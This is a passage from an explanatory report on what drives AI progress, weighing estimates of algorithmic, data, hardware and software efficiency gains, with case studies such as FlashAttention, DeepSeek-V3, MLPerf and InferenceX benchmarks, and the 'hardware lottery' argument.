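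Better algorithms reduced the need for compute long before language models. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), by Hernandez and Brown, cites Katja Grace's survey of progress in chess, Go, physics simulation and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving. In these fields, the gains from algorithms were 50 to 100 per cent as large as the gains from hardware, although Grace thought her sample probably favoured fast-moving problems. Hernandez and Brown found that by 2019 a developer could match AlexNet, the network at the start of Dally's argument, with one forty-fourth of the original training compute, an improvement of about 1.7 times a year.

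To measure software progress in language models, researchers usually estimate how much capability the growth in training compute should have added and attribute the remainder to better software. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to the way economists estimate technological progress, as the growth in output that extra workers and machines can't explain. The weakness of both methods is that anything the researcher fails to measure, or measures badly, ends up in the remainder.

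There are two main ways to do the calculation. The first is to choose a test score, find models that reached it at different dates and see how quickly the compute they needed fell. If one model needed 10²⁴ FLOP to reach the score and another needed 2×10²³ a year later, software improved by a factor of 5 in that year. The second is to fit a statistical model that relates compute, release date and capability across many AI systems.

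Both methods have little data to work with, because companies rarely publish their training compute and most tests become too easy within a few years. Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI post on software progress, gives an extreme example of how comparing too few models can mislead. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If progress continued at that rate for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million. That figure is implausible, but smaller distortions of the same kind affect every estimate based on a handful of models.

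The statistical models avoid this problem but need stronger assumptions. One model that Ho helped build was based on the assumption that all companies had equally good software at any given date, which he now calls clearly false. Parker Whitfill, another researcher, showed that this assumption could make the estimate too high or too low, and that true progress might be up to nine times slower than the model implied.

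Including error bars, the estimates that Ho collected range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The central estimates are closer together. Ho and colleagues got 3-fold in 2024 and 6-fold in a later study, Whitfill and two co-authors also got 3-fold, and Aaron Scher got 16-fold by comparing equally capable models. All of these estimates largely miss improvements in reinforcement learning and other stages after pre-training, because few companies disclose how much compute they use there. But some of the measured progress may come from developers preparing their models for the tests.

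Epoch AI published Ho's guess of about 10 times a year, and he sees an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. He presents this as a personal judgement that might change from day to day. His guess is higher than most central estimates because he tries to allow for the later stages of training. It seems safe to say that better software has cut the compute needed by a factor of several each year, but we can't tell from the evidence whether it has contributed more than the growth in compute or much less.

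### Gains that grow with compute

A tenfold gain in efficiency every year is hard to reconcile with the changes researchers have made. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate DeepSeek-V3 should have been about a million times as efficient. DeepSeek's engineers improved the design in several ways, but Ho points out that the two models are too similar for new algorithms to explain such a large gain.

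Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace the sources of a previously estimated 22,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They tested individual innovations on a very small language model, with 3.6 million parameters, and found that most made little difference. For example, a newer way of marking the order of words made training 1.44 times as efficient, while changes to the learning-rate schedule, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters, saved less than 5 per cent.

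The gains also didn't multiply. Based on separate tests of each change, four innovations together should have made the model 3.43 times as efficient, but when the team reversed all four at once, they measured a factor of only 1.33. They compare the separate tests to putting a Model T's engine into a modern car, where it would perform worse than in the original because the other parts don't suit it. Even with the results of other studies included, the small-scale gains could explain less than a 100-fold gain in efficiency.

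They then compared whole designs at different amounts of compute. Before 2017, many language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a text one token at a time and keep a running summary. Nearly all of today's leading models are transformers, which use attention to relate each token directly to earlier ones. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at about 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times as efficient at about 3×10¹⁶ FLOP.

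The scaling law shows why the advantage grows. With the same irreducible loss for both designs, the fitted exponent α was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the transformer's error falls faster as compute increases. To match a transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to

C^(0.093/0.067) ≈ C^1.39.

The transformer's advantage is the LSTM's compute divided by the transformer's, so it grows as C^0.39, or about 2.4 times for each tenfold increase in compute. If this continues up to 2×10²³ FLOP, which Gundlach and colleagues take as the leading edge in 2025, the advantage reaches roughly 10,000. They also include a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some of the model's parameters for each token, bringing the total to 21,400.

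Two changes account for 91 per cent of that total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. Moving from LSTMs to early transformers contributes a factor of 846. Another factor of almost 10 comes from correcting the advice of Kaplan and colleagues, who had recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that developers should increase model size and the amount of training text in equal proportion, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained. The earlier advice wasted little compute in small training runs, but the waste grew with the size of the run.

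If these results hold for large models, much of the progress that looked like a steady flow of inventions came from using one or two old ones on ever larger machines. Developers would still have gained from the transformer without buying more chips, but far less. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calculates from the same results that, with training compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the efficiency gain between 2017 and 2025 falls from 21,400 times to 155, and the doubling time rises from about 7 months to about 13.

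The usual calculation of effective compute then fails, because the software factor itself depends on compute. The measured improvement also depends heavily on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues show that a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers appears to improve by about 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs. They estimate that the same series has a constant twofold advantage over ordinary transformers, with no yearly improvement.

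This bears on the fear that AI systems could rapidly improve themselves by writing better software, without new chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only as far as the available training compute allows, so a sudden leap in algorithms would require more chips. Ho now thinks runaway software improvement is less likely than he used to, though still possible. Forethought adds that the argument can also work the other way, because some algorithms may become useful only on larger computers.

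The figure for 10²³ FLOP extends the curves at least five orders of magnitude beyond anything the team trained, since the largest LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP and the largest transformer runs about 10¹⁸. The final experiments took three days on eight chips. Over such a long extrapolation, small errors in the exponents lead to large errors in the result. For 2023 levels of compute, the sensitivity analysis starts from a total gain of 3,360, although the main text gives 6,930. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25 per cent moves that total anywhere from 485 to 35,860 if the curves must still match the measurements at 10¹⁶ FLOP, and from 17 to more than 2 million if they need not.

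The team may also have used worse training settings for the LSTM than for the transformer. Researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers well, and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. An earlier study of speech models also found that transformers improve faster with scale, which supports the direction of the result. The figure of 21,400 is much less certain and is best read as an illustration of how large the effect could be.

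### Better data

Gundlach and colleagues did not test different training data, and better data may account for much of the missing progress. Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading label for all the progress that compute doesn't explain, because much of it comes from better data. Developers used to train on largely unsorted web pages. They now filter the text heavily, choose the mixture carefully and add text written by other models, often aimed at the tasks they want the model to do well.

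Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes a direct test. The researchers took a published model recipe and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of them, and scored the results on ten fairly easy tests. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, compared with 3.7 for switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one.

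Multiplying the two gains gives 44, but changing both together improved efficiency only about 15 times over the six years, or 1.57 times a year. So these gains, like those from Gundlach and colleagues' four innovations, can't be multiplied together. The yearly figure is about half the lowest central estimate in Ho's collection. One reason may be that the experiment was too small to show gains that appear only at scale.

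Better data may matter less in the largest models. Poor text harms a small model because the model has little capacity to spare, while a large one can absorb a lot of poor text and still learn from the rest. Strict filtering also leaves less text, which the developer may then have to repeat many times. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped at low compute but became harmful at high compute. If that is typical, the twelvefold gain would shrink in larger models, while the transformer's advantage would grow. The Dwarkesh Podcast experiment didn't cover synthetic data or reinforcement learning, which have both become much more important since 2024.

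### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Two OpenAI models from 2025 show that a larger training run doesn't always produce a better model. GPT-5 was more capable than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier, yet it probably used less training compute. OpenAI hasn't published the figures, so this comparison relies on evidence gathered by outsiders. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, from the chip and AI industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 came from a new and much larger pre-training run that OpenAI spread across several clusters. GPT-5 would therefore have used less compute in total, unless OpenAI did an enormous amount of reinforcement learning on it.

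This is hard to reconcile with the view that progress simply follows the size of the training run. Algorithms that work better at larger scale don't easily explain it either, because the scale went down. Ho makes a similar point about the whole period. Capabilities improved without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data is the more likely reason.

But compute still mattered. SemiAnalysis attributes OpenAI's gains over those 18 months to work after pre-training, including a large increase in the compute used for reinforcement learning. OpenAI had moved its additional compute to a stage where it improved the models more, and reasoning models also use more compute for each answer. Ho thinks there is some chance that OpenAI trained o3 partly on GPT-4.5's outputs, in which case some of the compute used to train GPT-4.5 also contributed to later models.

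### Why the transformer suits parallel chips

The transformer, the most important algorithm in this argument, owes much of its success to the hardware. An LSTM can't start on one token until it has finished with the token before, so a text of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 steps in sequence. During training, a transformer can process all 1,000 tokens at once, because the whole text is already available. Most of its work is then large matrix multiplications, which are what GPUs and their tensor cores do fastest. Even if the two designs needed the same number of operations, the transformer would finish much sooner on the same chips.

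Gundlach and colleagues compare designs by counting operations, so their figure of 21,400 doesn't include this saving in time. It also doesn't include the saving from FlashAttention, a kernel that performs attention with fewer reads and writes to the chip's memory. They acknowledge that FlashAttention reduces time and energy without reducing the number of operations, and that methods for dividing a model among many chips made large training runs possible.

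The Dwarkesh Podcast researchers make a similar concession about their factor of 3.7 for model recipes. Larger runs tend to fail because training becomes unstable, memory fills up or the chips sit idle too long for lack of data. They think much research on model design was valuable mainly because it removed these obstacles and let developers use more compute. Since 200,000 chips are of little use for training a model that leaves them idle, some of the growth that the first explanation credits to buying chips depended on co-design.

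## How much of the claimed gain survives measurement

Dally's thousandfold and Huang's millionfold figures describe gains in speed and leave out cost. A developer with a fixed budget needs to know how much more computing each dollar buys. Epoch AI estimated this for the AI chips that companies bought in each quarter from 2023 to 2025. Performance per dollar rose by about 49 per cent a year, with a 90 per cent interval of 36 to 66 per cent. At that rate, a dollar would buy about 54 times as much computing after ten years. The ends of the interval would give 22 times and 159 times, so even the upper end is well below a thousand.

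### What a dollar buys

For each quarter, Epoch AI divides the combined performance of all the chips sold by the money spent on them:

performance per dollar = Σ (performance × units sold) / Σ (price × units sold)

The sums cover 24 types of chip, with prices in constant 2025 dollars. Performance here means peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so an 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one.

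Three years is a short base for a ten-year projection, especially since growth was uneven. Performance per dollar rose by 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Over ten years, the slow rate would give a gain of less than 2 times, and the fast one about 1,000 times. A longer comparison supports a rate between these two. Nvidia's GB300 has about 200 times the performance of the P100 of 2016 and costs about 5.5 times as much, so it delivers about 37 times the performance per dollar. Over nine years, that is also 49 per cent a year.

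The prices cover the chip or its module, but not the rest of the server, the network or the electricity. For Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI estimates what buyers paid, including Nvidia's large profit margin. Google and Amazon mostly keep their own chips or rent them out, so for those it uses what the two companies pay their manufacturers, which makes their chips look like better value compared with Nvidia's. Google's TPU v6e appears to offer almost six times as much performance per dollar as an H100, but an outside customer would probably have to pay more than Google does.

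The different prices affect the level of the series more than its growth. Between the first quarter and the last, Epoch AI's figures imply growth of about 46 per cent a year for Nvidia's main chips alone and about 40 per cent for all chips together. (The fitted trend of 49 per cent is higher because it uses every quarter.)

### From a thousand to 54, and from a million to a thousand

Dally's thousandfold figure and Epoch AI's 54-fold figure measure much the same progress. The table applies Epoch AI's counting method to Dally's comparison of the K20X with the H100.

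| Step | Divide by | Gain that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second, K20X to H100 | – | 1,000 |
| Weight each operation by its bits (32 and 8) | 4 | 250 |
| Leave out sparsity | 2 | 125 |
| Allow for dearer chips | 5.5 | 23 |

Dally's figure includes a factor of 16 from using shorter numbers. Weighting by bits divides this factor by 4, which is a compromise. Someone who gets equally good answers from 8-bit numbers could reasonably count the full 16, but someone who needs 32-bit precision should count none of it.

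Leaving out sparsity is easier to defend. Epoch AI's figures imply a rating for the H100 that matches its speed on ordinary models, without the doubling from skipping zeros. Hardly any buyers got that doubling. According to *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026), nobody used Nvidia's feature for sparse parameters, because it required pruning and retraining the model.

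The last step is the roughest because it applies the price increase between the P100 and the GB300 to the K20X and the H100. If the price rose only 2.3-fold between the latter two, the remaining gain is 54-fold instead of 23-fold. Both results are within the range that Epoch AI's interval implies for ten years.

Going from a thousandfold gain to Huang's millionfold gain takes another factor of 1,000, which the chips can't provide. Comparing a rack of 72 chips with a single older chip would add a factor of 72, though no gain per dollar. Software and a well-chosen workload would then need to add a factor of only 14. Huang may have reached his figure another way, but differences of 14-fold or more are easy to find in tests on real workloads.

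### Measured gains can be larger than the specifications suggest

Epoch AI's series uses peak speeds from specification sheets, and Epoch warns that real performance can differ substantially from them. Two sets of benchmark tests measure the difference.

MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs MLPerf, in which companies test their own systems under common rules and submit the results for review. Chip makers also help write the tests. MLCommons' *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0* (2026) thanks staff of Nvidia, AMD and Dell, among others, for creating them. Companies choose which tests to enter. Kim's *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again* reports that Nvidia was the only chip maker with results for every model in that round. Google did not submit its newest chip, and AMD submitted nothing for DeepSeek-R1, the most advanced model.

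SemiAnalysis runs the other set, InferenceX (formerly InferenceMAX), and publishes the code. It does the testing itself but depends on the industry for machines and help. Nvidia gave it access to GB300 systems and to every type of GPU from the past four years, and engineers from both Nvidia and AMD help tune the software. When SemiAnalysis' own GB300 cluster was down, the cloud company CoreWeave lent it two racks. With this support, each chip probably runs close to its best, which is better than many ordinary customers would manage.

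InferenceX reports a curve for each system because a chip can serve many users slowly or a few users quickly. In one configuration in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026), raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut each chip's total output from about 5,900 tokens a second to 200. Any comparison of two systems therefore depends on the speed per user at which the systems are run.

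*InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) compared Blackwell systems with the previous generation on DeepSeek-R1. Blackwell produced 9.7 times as many tokens per dollar at 40 tokens a second per user, and 65 times as many at 116. By Epoch AI's measure of peak performance, a GB300 offers only about 2.3 times as much per dollar as an H100. So in this case, judging by specification sheets would understate the gain from new hardware.

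This result also favours Huang. In 2024 he promised up to 30 times the inference performance of the H100, and SemiAnalysis objected that he was comparing a bad case for the old generation with a reasonable one for the new. Two years later, SemiAnalysis measured up to 100 times as many tokens per chip in its own tests. Shorter number formats explain only part of this gain, which was still up to 65 times when both systems used 8-bit numbers.

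Most of the advantage seems to come from the connections between chips. DeepSeek-R1 is a mixture-of-experts model, so the chips that hold different experts must exchange data for every token. Blackwell racks connect 72 chips at full speed, while the older servers connect 8 and rely on a network 7 to 10 times slower to reach other chips. A comparison within the Blackwell generation isolates the effect of these connections. At 60 tokens a second per user, each GPU in a 72-chip rack produced almost three times as many tokens as a similar GPU in an 8-chip server. At 130 tokens a second per user, the rack had almost no advantage, and its tokens cost more.

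Very large ratios also tend to appear near the limit of what the older machine can do. For example, Ibarra and colleagues compared Nvidia's next system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, with a GB300 rack running July 2026 software, using CoreWeave figures that they had not verified. For the same power, Rubin produced about twice as many tokens at speeds up to 100 tokens a second per user and about four times as many at 200. The ratio reached 5.4 at 300 tokens a second, the fastest speed the GB300 could manage. At 350, only Rubin could serve the model, so no ratio exists.

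Nvidia's headline figure for Rubin is 10 times as many tokens per megawatt as a GB200 rack running 2025 software, at 150 tokens a second. The size of the gain depends heavily on which software the older machine runs. At 200 tokens a second, a Rubin token costs a fifth as much as a GB200 token with the 2025 software, but a third as much with the 2026 software. A factor of about 1.7 in the fivefold saving therefore comes from software improvements that GB200 owners can also use. The same caution applies to Nvidia's claims that the GB300 produces 50 times the output per megawatt and cuts token costs 35-fold. *NVIDIA touts GB300 to slash AI agent inference costs* (Bacudo, 2026) explains that Nvidia takes both figures from InferenceX data and that the fall in costs applies to low-latency work.

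### Faster software on the same chips

MLPerf makes the effect of software easier to see, because companies often enter the same machine again. On the Llama 2 70B test, the best systems improved by up to 50 per cent in six months, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (2025), but that figure doesn't separate new chips from new software. In the April 2026 round, NVIDIA (2026) reported that six months of software changes had let the same GB300 systems produce up to 2.7 times as many tokens on DeepSeek-R1. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* contrasts this with AMD's gain of 3.1 times in the same round, which was only slightly larger and came from a new chip.

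How much software improvements add depends on how good the software was to begin with. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, followed one large model for six weeks after its release. On Nvidia's B200, output at a fixed speed per user rose about 1.7 times with no change in power. On AMD's MI355X, output per chip rose 110-fold in 26 days, from 20.4 to 2,256 tokens a second, according to SemiAnalysis' *MI355X DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SGLang* (2026). But the first AMD version relied on generic fallback code and was hardly usable, giving each user one or two tokens a second. By contrast, Nvidia's older H200 gained nothing in four months on DeepSeek-R1, because its software was already close to the limit of the hardware.

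A software update can make a ranking of chips out of date within weeks. In SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* (2026), a test that replays real coding sessions, the MI355X matched one B200 configuration on performance per dollar until 21 August 2026, when an update put that configuration ahead.

A specification sheet can be wrong even about which number format gains more speed. Blackwell Ultra is listed as being as fast as the first Blackwell chips with 8-bit numbers and 1.5 times as fast with 4-bit numbers. Patel and colleagues measured it as up to 1.5 times as fast with 8-bit numbers but only 1.1 times as fast with 4-bit numbers. They suspect that the software for the new chip was unfinished.

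Training also still runs far below the chip's peak speed. According to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Blackwell GB300 Sets New AI Training Records* (2026), Nvidia reported that training speed on the GB300 rose from 1,088 trillion to 1,648 trillion operations per second per chip between November 2025 and June 2026. If the training used 8-bit numbers, for which the chip's peak is about 5,000 trillion operations per second without sparsity, that is a rise from 22 to 33 per cent of the peak.

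When a model answers a single user, the shortfall can be larger. Eight B200 chips together can read 64 trillion bytes of memory per second. The open model GLM-5 in 4-bit form needs about 21 billion bytes for each token, so by the roofline calculation it could generate about 3,000 tokens a second. The fastest result that SemiAnalysis had recorded for this model on a long prompt was 181 tokens a second, on a GB300 rack. The chips were losing time between tasks because ordinary software starts thousands of separate kernels one after another. A new program called TileRT joins them into one kernel that runs continuously. It reached 340 tokens a second on eight B200 chips, even though it used 8-bit numbers and so had to read twice as much for each token. However, each group of eight chips can serve only one user at a time.

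Speed gains matter little if the answers are wrong. Shan and colleagues found that one of Nvidia's programs contained a kernel built for lists of 4,096 numbers, but the new DeepSeek model needed lists of 7,168. Nvidia's engineers had removed the check that reported the mismatch, and for more than a week the program ran without crashing but could produce invalid text. InferenceX now runs school-level mathematics problems alongside its speed tests, although Patel and colleagues admit that the problems are too easy to reveal small losses in accuracy.

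Claims about energy are harder to check. Masthan Ali, Danish and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference*, excluded studies that claimed better efficiency without measuring energy. Among the 123 studies they kept, they found no consistent way of evaluating how energy savings affected speed and accuracy.

### FlashAttention

Tri Dao and colleagues introduced the kernel FlashAttention in 2022 after noticing that attention spends most of its time moving data.

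In attention, each token has three lists of numbers, called its query, key and value. Multiplying one token's query by another token's key gives a score for how relevant the second token is to the first. The model turns the scores into weights that add up to one and uses them to average the values. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the scores for one token, the weight on token j is

w_j = e^(s_j) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + …).

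For a text of 8,000 tokens, each of a model's many attention components compares every token with every other, which gives 64 million scores. At 2 bytes each, the scores take up 128 million bytes, far more than fits in the small, fast memory beside the chip's arithmetic circuits. The standard method writes the scores to main memory, reads them back to calculate the weights, writes the weights to main memory, and reads them back to average the values. This moves about 512 million bytes. If each query, key, value and result is a list of 128 numbers, together they take up only about 8 million bytes.

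The difficulty is that the bottom of the fraction includes every score, so it seems impossible to finish any weight before calculating them all. FlashAttention gets round this by keeping running totals:

1. It loads a block of queries into the fast memory, along with the first block of keys and values.
2. For each query, it calculates the scores for this block and keeps three things: the highest score so far, m; the sum of e^(s−m) over the scores; and the sum of e^(s−m) times the matching values.
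3. It discards the scores and loads the next block of keys and values. If that block contains a higher score, m′, it multiplies both old sums by e^(m−m′) before adding the new terms. For example, if the highest score rises from 2 to 5, the old sums shrink to about 5 per cent of their size.
4. After the last block, it divides the second sum by the first and writes the result to the main memory.

The method gives the same answer as the standard one, apart from rounding, but the full table of scores never has to leave the chip. During training, the method recalculates the scores when it needs them again, because that is quicker than storing them.

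In a test with a GPT-2 model, Dao and colleagues found that the new attention kernel increased the arithmetic from 66.6 billion to 75.2 billion operations but cut memory traffic from 40.3 billion bytes to 4.4 billion and time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. The kernel is slightly worse by FLOP count, yet nearly six times as fast. The effect on a whole model is smaller because attention is only part of the work. Training was 15 per cent faster than the existing record for the language model BERT-large, and up to three times as fast for GPT-2 as with a common software library.

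Programmers also had to rewrite the software to get the same gain on newer hardware. The second version of FlashAttention reached only about 35 per cent of the H100's peak speed. The third version, designed around that chip's new features, reached 75 per cent.

### DeepSeek-V3

FlashAttention changes one kernel without changing the model. The Chinese company DeepSeek designed its whole 2024 V3 model around the slow links between its chips. It had Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same arithmetic speed but slower links.

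DeepSeek's technical report describes a model that has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. This reduces the arithmetic but requires chips to send tokens to one another. Links between servers were about a third as fast as links within a server, so DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four servers. It also reserved part of each chip for communication and scheduled most transfers to run during calculations.

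DeepSeek did most of the large multiplications with 8-bit numbers. The H800's tensor cores were not precise enough when adding long series of 8-bit products, so the engineers moved the partial sums to more precise circuits after every 128 terms. In tests on smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25 per cent of the loss from 16-bit training.

DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at $5.576 million, for 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It said at the time that this left out earlier research and experiments. If the final run was 10 to 23 per cent of research compute spending, as Denain and Wu estimated for three other companies, the total was between $24 million and $56 million.

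Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which is similar in quality to V3 by DeepSeek's own tests, took about 30.8 million chip-hours, more than eleven times as many as V3's pre-training. Llama also needed more than eleven times as many operations, about 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP compared with 3.3×10²⁴ for V3's pre-training, by the usual estimate of six FLOP per parameter per token. Both developers therefore got about 340 trillion operations per second from each chip, and almost all of the difference in chip-hours came from V3 needing fewer operations.

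The work on the hardware did add something. A mixture-of-experts model running on chips with slow links would normally leave them idle much of the time, but DeepSeek kept its chips as busy as Meta kept better-connected ones with a simpler model. Still, 340 trillion operations per second is only about 23 per cent of the 8-bit peak that Denain and Wu assume for the H800.

Another V3 feature, which helps mainly after training, is a set of extra components that predict several tokens ahead. The main model then checks these predictions in a single pass, which adds little time because the chip would otherwise be idle while waiting for memory. In one of Patel and colleagues' tests on DeepSeek-R1, which has the same design, this cut the cost of a million tokens from $0.251 to $0.057. The gain shrinks when a chip serves many users at once, because it then has less idle time.

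### Designing the chip and the software together

DeepSeek could change its model but not its chips. Few studies vary both, and even fewer compare the result with improving only the model or only the chips.

*Learning to Formulate* (Ding and Shang, 2026) compares optimizing software alone with optimizing software and chip together, using a simulated research GPU called Ventus that runs a language model with half a billion parameters. It measures each task's time as a fraction of the time on a reference design, then searches for the design that makes the largest fraction as small as possible, within a limit on chip area. The best software on the original chip cut that fraction to 0.934. Changing the chip too cut it to 0.428, which makes the joint design about 2.2 times as fast as the software-only one by this measure.

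One of Ding and Shang's examples shows why it can help to change hardware and software together. Programs multiply large matrices in small square tiles, and with larger tiles they reuse more of the data they fetch. A 64-by-64 tile ran slowly on the original chip because it needed more registers (tiny stores next to the arithmetic circuits) than were available. A software engineer would reject the tile, and a chip designer would see no reason to add registers that existing programs couldn't use. When Ding and Shang allowed the tile, the registers and the cache to change together, the large tile became part of the best design.

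The 2.2-fold gain is small compared with the gains chip makers claim, and it may not carry over to commercial products. Ding and Shang simulated prompts of 128 tokens and extrapolated to 512. Some of the gain may also come from a better chip, which would have helped the old software too. On a real Nvidia chip, where they could change only the software, their method beat a widely used program by 7.5 per cent. This suggests that improving mature software on a fixed chip yields little, which is consistent with their argument for changing both.

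Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Co-Design Scaling Laws via Roofline Modelling for On-Device LLMs*, kept the chip fixed and fitted the model to it. They used Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small computer for robots and vehicles, and searched for the model design θ that would

minimise L(θ), subject to T(θ) ≤ T_max and M(θ) ≤ M_max,

where L is the loss, T the response time and M the memory used. The limits matter because two models with the same loss can run at very different speeds. Adding layers increases memory traffic in proportion, for example, while widening the layers increases it with the square of the width.

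The team trained 170 models on 10 billion tokens each and fitted a scaling law to predict loss from design choices such as depth, width and cache size. They predicted response time using the roofline model and measurements of 1,942 designs on the device. The resulting model was as fast as Alibaba's Qwen2.5-0.5B and had 19.42 per cent lower perplexity on a standard collection of text. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so its loss was about 0.22 lower.

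Under the scaling law, a reduction of that size could otherwise require many times the training compute. But Alibaba designed its model for general use, and the two models may differ in their training as well as their fit to the device. The figure is what a buyer of that device could gain by switching models, and hardware-aware design may account for only part of it.

### The falling price of a fixed capability

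Most users care about what it costs to get a certain quality of answer, not how a gain divides between chips, software and models. That cost has fallen much faster than the price of computing. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of a model matching GPT-3.5 on a broad test of knowledge fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, a drop of about 280-fold, or 19-fold a year. In March 2025, Epoch AI found that prices had fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance, with a median of 50-fold.

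If chips gain 49 per cent a year per dollar, they account for a factor of about 1.5 in that 50-fold fall, which leaves a factor of about 33 for everything else, including better algorithms, data and software. Serving a particular model can also become much cheaper within weeks. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Says Blackwell Software Optimizations Cut DeepSeek V4 Token Costs* reports NVIDIA's claim that software alone cut the cost of a million tokens on the GB300 from about $0.30 to $0.06 in about a month. That rate is not a sound basis for estimating a full year's fall, because it comes from the same early tuning, whose gains soon level off.

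Estimates disagree partly because they track different capabilities. If only one expensive model could reach a score last year, that score may become cheap to reach as soon as a few competitors catch up. The price of reaching an older, easier score has less room to fall. Some cheap models may also have trained on material close to the test, and so match an older model's score without being as useful.

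The price per token can mislead as well. If a reasoning model costs a tenth as much per token but writes twenty times as many tokens, each answer costs twice as much. The price also depends on speed. According to Patel and colleagues, Anthropic offered a fast mode for its Claude Opus 4.6 model at roughly 2.5 times the speed and 6 to 12 times the price. They explain that this needs no new hardware, because the same hardware can generate each answer faster if it produces less output in total.

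Finally, prices include profit. Patel and colleagues estimated that Crusoe, a cloud company, charged $5.40 per million output tokens for DeepSeek-R1 when its costs were at most about $2.96, assuming it used good hardware and the latest software. For input tokens, it charged $1.35, with estimated costs of at most $0.23. A price war could cut such prices by half or more without any technical progress, and a company with little competition could keep its prices steady while its costs fell.

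## Whether specialised hardware limits what can be built

The gains described so far went to models that suit the chips developers already own. A different kind of model might do better on different chips, but hardly anyone can afford to find out. Hooker (2020) calls this problem the "hardware lottery", in which a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives.

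### Ideas that had to wait for chips

Her main example is neural networks. Backpropagation, the method for working out how to adjust each parameter during training, dates from the 1960s. By 1989 researchers had combined it with convolutional networks, the family that includes AlexNet. But deep networks did not gain wide acceptance until the early 2010s.

Hooker blames most of the delay on hardware. The processors of the time carried out instructions one at a time and fetched their data through a single channel to memory, which made large matrix multiplications very slow. Engineers built parallel machines in the 1980s, but mostly for programs that reasoned with logical rules, then the leading approach to AI. A few neural-network chips followed in the 1990s and failed because they had too few customers to cover the cost of custom silicon. GPUs happened to avoid this problem because video game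 players had already paid for their development. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

Researchers were short of labelled images as well as suitable hardware, and Hooker accepts that a breakthrough usually needs several conditions at once. Still, the cat example is good evidence that the wrong hardware can make a sound idea look hopeless.

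Ideas that are still waiting for suitable hardware are much harder to identify. Hooker's candidate is the capsule network, an image-recognition design meant to track how an object's parts fit together and to handle rotated images better. Some of its steps are hard to express as large matrix multiplications. Capsule networks run reasonably well on ordinary processors, but Barham and Isard found in 2019 that they run very badly on GPUs and TPUs. Researchers therefore could not train large ones efficiently, and nobody knows whether large ones would have worked well. Hooker admits that it is hard to test whether an idea would have succeeded on other hardware. This is the main weakness of her theory, because an idea that failed for lack of suitable hardware looks much the same as a bad idea.

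### The case against relying on matrix multiplication

In October 2025 Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind applied Hooker's argument to current chips in *All in on MatMul?*, a post on Computer Architecture Today, a blog of the professional group SIGARCH. They accept that chips built for matrix multiplication made deep learning possible, but argue that these chips now discourage other approaches. A researcher who can express a problem as a series of matrix multiplications can use decades of work on chips and compilers, while one who can't has to start from almost nothing. Most people therefore choose matrix multiplication, so chip makers see more demand for it and specialise further. Other approaches then have too few users to get the support they would need to attract more.

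Specialising hardware for matrix multiplication would do no harm if that operation were enough for every kind of intelligence, but Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg point out that nobody has shown that it is. They also think that more of the same brings modest returns, and cite Kaplan and colleagues for the claim that doubling the compute improves the loss by only about 5 per cent, though the scaling exponent of 0.05 gives about 3.4 per cent. A better algorithm can occasionally do far more. Hardware became about 30,000 times as fast between the 1980s and 2020, and Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg estimate that a single invention, the k-d tree, sped up the search for the stored items most like a given one by about as much.

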